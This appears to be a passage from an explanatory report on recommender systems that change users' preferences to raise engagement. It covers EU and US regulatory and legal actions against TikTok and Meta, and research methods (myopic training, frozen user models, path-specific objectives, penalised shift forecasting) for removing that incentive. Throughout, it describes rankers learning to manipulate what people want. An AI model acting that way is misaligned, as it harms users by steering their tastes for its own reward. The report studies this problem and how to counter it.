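Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act go furthest. They require platforms to assess risks including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being and negative effects on public debate, and the possible remedies include changes to the recommender. The Commission can therefore question what a company trains its ranker to maximise without having to prove intent. But it must connect the ranker to one of the listed risks, and a change in users' preferences isn't one by itself.

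The DSA covers "addictive design" through these two Articles. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, says that the term lacks a precise definition, and argues that it should describe a whole service whose interface features, user data and algorithms all serve to maximise engagement. On that reading, removing infinite scroll would not be enough if the ranker kept the same objective.

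### The cases against TikTok and Meta

Between February and early November 2026, the Commission issued three preliminary findings against TikTok and one, over addictive design, against Facebook and Instagram. In February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. TikTok called this picture of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A finding in July concerned TikTok's protection of minors. The finding against Meta, also from July, covers much the same features as the February one, including personalised recommendations (Fakti, *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*). In February the Commission also opened proceedings against the shopping platform Shein, partly over points and similar rewards for activity.

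The finding of 6 November comes closest to steering. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's For You feed shows more and more videos about sadness or body image to users who take an interest in them. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that officials called the finding the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system. The officials analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, choosing material that was legal and within TikTok's own rules. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

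The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for. It has suggested disabling viewing time as a signal, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. TikTok has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and can contest the evidence. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

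This case concerns the signals that a recommender rewards, which an order to remove autoplay would not change. The alleged wrong is harm from repetition, and a feed can become repetitive just by learning what a user already watches. The Commission therefore doesn't need to show that TikTok changed anyone's preferences. Its remedy would also leave some incentive to change them, because a system rewarded for satisfying stated wishes can gain by changing what people wish for. But using stated wishes would give users a better chance to act on their second-order desires.

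Martin also cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok had made changes meant to prevent such repetition but withheld them from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Such a control group is hard to defend when the company already suspects that the unchanged version does harm.

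### Two proposed EU laws

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two further laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that these proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Parliament and the Council can still amend both.

The KIDS Act would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had inspired this provision. Of all the European rules, it addresses the source of the incentive most directly. But a ranker that gave 99 per cent of the weight to watch time and 1 per cent to a survey answer might comply, because it would not rely solely on engagement. Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children* explains that the proposal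 would also require recommenders that minors can control, tune and reset, and would make platforms prove that their services are safe. Putting the burden of proof on platforms could matter as much as the ban, since the companies hold most of the evidence.

For adults, the Digital Fairness Act would mainly regulate interfaces. According to The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), consumers could switch off uninterrupted autoplay, notifications unrelated to their own activity, rewards for frequent or timed use, and features that simulate personal relationships. Even with all four switched off, a ranking system could still score higher on its objective by changing the user's tastes.

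### American verdicts and statutes

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over the design of the apps. In March 2026, in the first such case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury determined that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, which Meta disputes.

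Most of the money has come from settlements. In August, Meta agreed with nearly every state and territory to pay up to $18 billion and to change Instagram and Facebook, according to *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the figure at $17.1 billion. In October, Meta settled with two teenagers just as their case was coming to trial in Los Angeles, which left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. Opening arguments were due on 4 November. Thousands of similar cases are pending.

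A negligence claim can challenge an engagement objective only as part of a design that injured a particular person. The two teenagers blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. A viewer whose interests a feed had shifted from cookery to football would have no injury to show. A jury's finding that managers meant to hook young people is about the company's conduct and does not settle whether a ranker learned to change its users.

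In 2024, California and New York passed laws that don't require intent or proof of harm. They restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents, and they define such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user or the user's device. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand while a trade group's challenge continued. These laws limit how a platform can steer each child individually. They don't cover adults, and they would allow a feed that showed every child the same clips, chosen because they keep children watching.

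## Training methods meant to remove or limit the incentive

Engineers can try to remove a recommender's incentive to change its users, or try to keep the users as they are. Krueger and colleagues pointed out that the first approach doesn't prevent accidental changes, and that the second could lead a system to stop people from changing their minds.

### Optimising only the next reaction

Myopic training is the simplest method. A policy trained this way gains nothing from showing a clip that will make the viewer keener tomorrow, and engineers can train it without a model of her preferences. However, they must make sure that the way they compare and replace rankers doesn't reward those longer-term gains. Myopic training also rules out useful planning. A myopic policy won't show the viewer a tennis clip to find out whether she likes tennis if another clip is more likely to get a click today.

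Removing long-term planning from a recommender doesn't stop its users' preferences from drifting. The viewer whose click rate on football rose from 55 to 72 per cent in six weeks was served by a ranker fitted only to the previous week's clicks. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders on simulated users. Both pushed users' preferences towards the same place, though the myopic one did so less strongly.

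### Scoring against a fixed user model

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, propose to score a recommender on the clicks that a model predicts instead of the clicks that the user makes:

1. Engineers train a separate model to predict what a user would click on, given her original preferences.
2. They freeze the model.
3. They train the recommender to maximise the clicks that the frozen model predicts.

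If the recommender turns a user into a football fan, the model's predictions stay the same, so the reward doesn't rise. The recommender still gets more reward by choosing posts she would have liked before the change, so it keeps personalising her feed.

This works only if the model predicts the original user's clicks, and a model fitted to ordinary logs may not. Suppose a viewer clicks on 40 per cent of football clips when football is new to her and 70 per cent once she has seen a lot of it, but always clicks on 50 per cent of cookery clips. If two-thirds of the football displays in the log came after she had seen a lot of football, the model will predict a click rate of 60 per cent for football. A recommender trained on those predictions will show her football, though she originally preferred cookery, and she will come to like it.

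Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, raise this objection in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They test for goal-directed influence by asking whether a system's policy would be different if its actions affected the world differently. In the football example, if repetition had no effect on the viewer, the model would predict 40 per cent for football and the recommender would choose cookery instead. The policy therefore depends on how clips change her, although her actual clicks never enter its reward.

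The causal diagram in *Agent Incentives* looks the same whether or not the user model has this flaw. Kenton and colleagues conclude that engineers can trust such diagrams only if the rule that determines each variable, apart from the system's decisions, is independent of the other rules. Here the rule for predicting clicks depends on the rule by which people change, because engineers fitted the first rule to data that the second produced.

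Everitt and colleagues recognized that the model must not learn the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system showed that post alone. Most platforms have little of the data this requires, because nearly all their users have already seen thousands of posts. The closest available data comes from a new user's first screen, but she may bring habits from another app.

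A frozen model also goes out of date, as Kasirzadeh and Evans pointed out. Engineers could refit it every month, but each new version would treat as "original" a viewer whom the app had influenced for another month. If the policy's training counted rewards from after the next refit, the policy could also increase its reward by changing the viewer before that refit.

### Leaving changed preferences out of the objective

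In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed a more general method. They call part of a system's environment delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example. They call the rest of the environment robust, and the system may use it freely.

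In the video app, let A be a recommendation, S the robust state (such as the viewer's subscriptions), Z her preferences and R the reward from her clicks. A recommendation can lead to reward in several ways:

- A₀ → S₁ → R₁: she subscribes to a football channel and clicks on its next clip.
- A₀ → Z₁ → R₁: the recommended clip makes her like football more, so she clicks on another.
- A₀ → S₁ → Z₂ → R₂: her new subscription fills the screen with football, which changes her taste, and she then clicks more.

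A path-specific objective counts the first path and leaves out the other two. On the diagram, this means deleting the arrows that run from A and S into Z. The policy then chooses the action a that maximises

E[ U(a, Z(ā)) ]

where U is the total reward and Z(ā) is the course her preferences would have taken after some default action ā.

In the earlier choice between clips A and B, B introduces a new subject and leads to 5.7 expected clicks in total, compared with 5.0 for A, although B itself has only a 30 per cent chance of a click. If A is the default, the objective uses a later click rate of 50 per cent after either clip. B's total falls to 0.3 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.8, so the policy shows A, even if the viewer would have been glad of the new subject. Unlike a myopic policy, this one can still show her a tennis clip to find out whether she already likes tennis, because that gain comes from better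 information rather than from changing her.

The method also works when preferences change for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can reach an ice cream by a long route, for a reward of 1, or by a short route, for a reward of 10. A person beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route, unless the person has ended up in the river anyway, in which case it takes the short one. A recommender with this kind of objective would have no incentive to make a viewer a football fan, but it would show her football if she became one. It would do the same if its own clips had made her a fan by accident, so each accidental change becomes the starting point for the next decision.

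To compute the objective, designers have to estimate how preferences would develop after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- Simulate how preferences would develop under some other policy that the designers trust.
- Use a rule for how preferences usually change.
- Assume that preferences stay as they are now, which is reasonable if they change little.

They treat the frozen user model as an example of the third. Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. On X, for example, the new accounts that users followed seem to have prolonged the algorithm's effect on their opinions, and a policy that treated follows as robust could still gain by encouraging them.

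In the third path, the subscription S₁ affects clicks both directly and through the viewer's changed taste, but the calculation counts only the direct effect. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to observe a viewer who had subscribed but whose tastes developed as if she hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, no experiment can identify such effects without further assumptions. Designers can build those assumptions into a simulation, but they can't fully check them on real people.

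Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a site may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well. The outer loop scored the learners as if readers' interests had followed a baseline. Across 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the change in interests, left accuracy about the same, and had no appreciable effect on how loyalty changed. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, reduced the change in interests at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the learners more accurate.

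Readers' interests still drifted under every version, and a site that chose articles at random also caused some drift. In this simulation, readers always grow more interested in what they see, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topic more often. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear from many sides. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, since seven weeks with the algorithm changed opinions, and nobody has shown that the ranker had learned to change them.

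### Forecasting and penalising preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues start from the effect instead of the incentive. They forecast how a new recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it, and then penalise it for changes that depart from a baseline. They represent a user's preferences at step t as a vector uₜ and the item she chooses as a vector xₜ, and take the item's value to her to be the inner product xₜ · uₜ. The forecast has three steps:

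1. Engineers train a model on logs of what users saw and chose. It estimates a user's present preferences from her history, and training adjusts the estimates until they account for her next choice.
2. The new policy picks a list of items, the model simulates her choice from it, and the simulation adds both to her history.
3. The simulation repeats this many times, and the average over many runs gives her expected preferences under the new policy.

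Earlier recommenders have already influenced the users whose behavior was logged. A second model therefore estimates those users' initial preferences from their later choices, so that engineers can simulate how those preferences would have developed if a different policy had been used from the start.

Everything rests on an assumed formula for how preferences produce choices, because a log contains only the choices. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one from economics, the conditional logit:

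P(she chooses x) ∝ (share of x in the list) × exp(β x · u)

where β measures how consistently she picks what she values. Suppose instead that the top place on the screen doubles the odds of a choice, and the formula leaves this out. A viewer who sees football first and cookery second picks football 70 per cent of the time. The app then swaps the two, and she picks football only 37 per cent of the time. The model would report that she had lost interest in football, though her tastes hadn't changed.

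In the simulation, the estimates stayed fairly accurate when the formula was somewhat wrong. A worse formula also predicted choices less well, which engineers could notice. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce exactly the same choices, so this check can miss errors.

The next task is to decide which shifts to penalise. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good ones. They name a few "safe shifts", which they trust not to be very harmful, and measure how far a policy departs from them. One is for preferences to stay as they began. The other is for preferences to develop as they would under a recommender that picks at random. The distance is

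D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

where uₜ is what the user wants by then under the new policy and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what she would have wanted under the safe shift. If the app leads a viewer to a football clip that is worth 0.9 to her by then but would have been worth 0.4 under the safe shift, the clip adds 0.5, and ten such clips add 5.

The formula counts only the items she chooses. If the app showed her only football and her taste for cooking faded, D would not reflect the loss, as long as she liked football no more than she would have anyway.

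To train the system, engineers multiply each of the two distances by a weight and subtract both from engagement. If both weights are one-third, the objective equals the average of three values for each item the user chooses: its value under her present preferences, under her initial preferences, and under the preferences she would have had with a random feed. She chooses by her present preferences, so the policy scores higher if those stay close to the baselines. It therefore has an incentive to control her preferences, but only toward less change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained solely to match initial preferences would try to keep people's preferences from changing.

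Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. All users start near 130 degrees, but they choose more consistently near 80 and 270 degrees, which raises engagement there. The simulation was built this way so that a long-horizon policy could gain engagement by shifting users' preferences. The totals over each run, with exact knowledge of the simulated users, were as follows.

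| Recommender | Value by present preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Measured by the sum, the long-horizon policy was 35 per cent worse than the myopic one, which was 40 per cent worse than the penalised one. The penalised policy's lead over the myopic one is less impressive than it looks, because it was trained to maximise that same sum. The separate columns are more informative. They show that the ordinary long-horizon policy got the most engagement, but with items that people would have valued at slightly below zero by their initial preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by 30 per cent, to below the myopic level, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

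A company would have to use learned models of its users instead of exact knowledge. When Carroll and colleagues did this, they still ranked the penalised policy far above the unpenalised one. But they estimated a sum of 7.17 for an unpenalised policy whose true figure was 3.36. The overestimate was largest for the kind of policy that engineers would most need to detect.

The random-feed baseline is meant to approximate having no recommender at all. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences of someone who could survey all the content and choose freely, but no such person exists. A random feed also influences people. If 60 per cent of the clips in the catalogue are about football, everyone sees mostly football, and the resulting preferences would count as natural under this method. In the simulation, the random feed moved people away from where the two unpenalised recommenders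 pushed them. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that random selection drove simulated interests towards extremes, though slowly. Platforms also have little data on people who have used a random feed for long, so the model would have to extrapolate.

### Asking users instead of counting clicks

A company can also change what it rewards by asking people what they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a 2026 study of young adults, shows one way to ask. Participants reacted to a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content at most one coin. A fixed budget makes people weigh one kind of content against another, which rating each post separately doesn't.

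People also know things about themselves that aren't in a recommender's data. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that members of the film site MovieLens predicted their own ratings better than recommenders did. Most of the films they rated were among the hundred that the site ranked highest for them, and within that hundred its predictions barely separated the films they would like from the rest. The comparison depends on how much data the recommender has, and monthly snapshots that missed members' latest ratings exaggerated their lead over the recommenders in ordering films.

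Answers are hard to get, and most of the MovieLens prompts went unanswered. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low response to weekly surveys on POPROX, a research platform for news recommendation, even though its designers had cut the surveys to one question per topic. If the few who answer are unusually keen on the service, a model trained on their answers will be inaccurate for everyone else. Controls that require effort from users raise the same concern. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study of how people use feedback to shape their feeds, notes that its own sample may over-represent engaged and educated users.

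People can also use ordinary reactions to request certain recommendations. In the music experiment of *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), people who had an incentive to shape their later recommendations gave more likes and dislikes and spent less time on each song. They also gave more likes when nobody had told them which behaviour the system tracked. An engineer who read the extra likes as greater enjoyment would be mistaken. A button that clearly means "more of this" would let people make such requests without distorting the other signals.

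A recommender can also steer survey answers. Suppose the app asks a viewer how well football clips match her interests. She answers 2 out of 5 at first, and 5 after five months of football clips. Both answers are honest, but a long-horizon policy rewarded for high answers would gain by turning her into a fan, just as one rewarded for clicks would. Surveys help with clips that people watch but don't want, but they don't stop a system from changing what people want. A viewer's answers may also change when her tastes haven't, as when listeners' ratings of songs shifted towards a recommender's prediction.

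If a company questions the viewer before she sees a clip, as MovieLens did with films, that clip can't affect her answer, but earlier recommendations may already have. The company could instead keep scoring the app on her January answer, but that would have the same problem as the frozen model. She could confirm or revise her wishes from time to time, preferably away from the feed.

### What platforms have reported using

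Meta uses its survey model in ranking Facebook Reels. Videos with a high predicted match to the viewer's interests get a modest boost, and videos with a low predicted match move down. Meta also uses the predictions at the retrieval stage, to reorder its list of each user's interests and to train the models that find candidate videos. In A/B tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

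Meta's own figures suggest that the videos suited people better. But Meta uses the survey prediction alongside predicted clicks and watch time, and it judged the change partly by engagement and retention. A version that made people keener on Reels could still have done well in those tests. Viewers also answered the survey question after watching, so their answers include any effect the feed had already had on them.

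Instagram's declared interests are a form of user control already in use, and the rankers at X and LinkedIn are myopic in form, though neither company presents this as a protection for users. The papers on frozen user models, path-specific objectives and penalised preference shifts report no deployment. Lost engagement may be one reason. Luo and colleagues describe total engagement as the central business metric of the short-video platform they studied, and a penalty that cut it by about 30 per cent would be hard to justify there. Forecasting preference shifts is easier than penalising them, because it needs only logs of what users saw and chose. A platform could forecast the shifts a new ranker would cause, launch it on a small scale, and compare the forecast with what people then did, without giving up any engagement.
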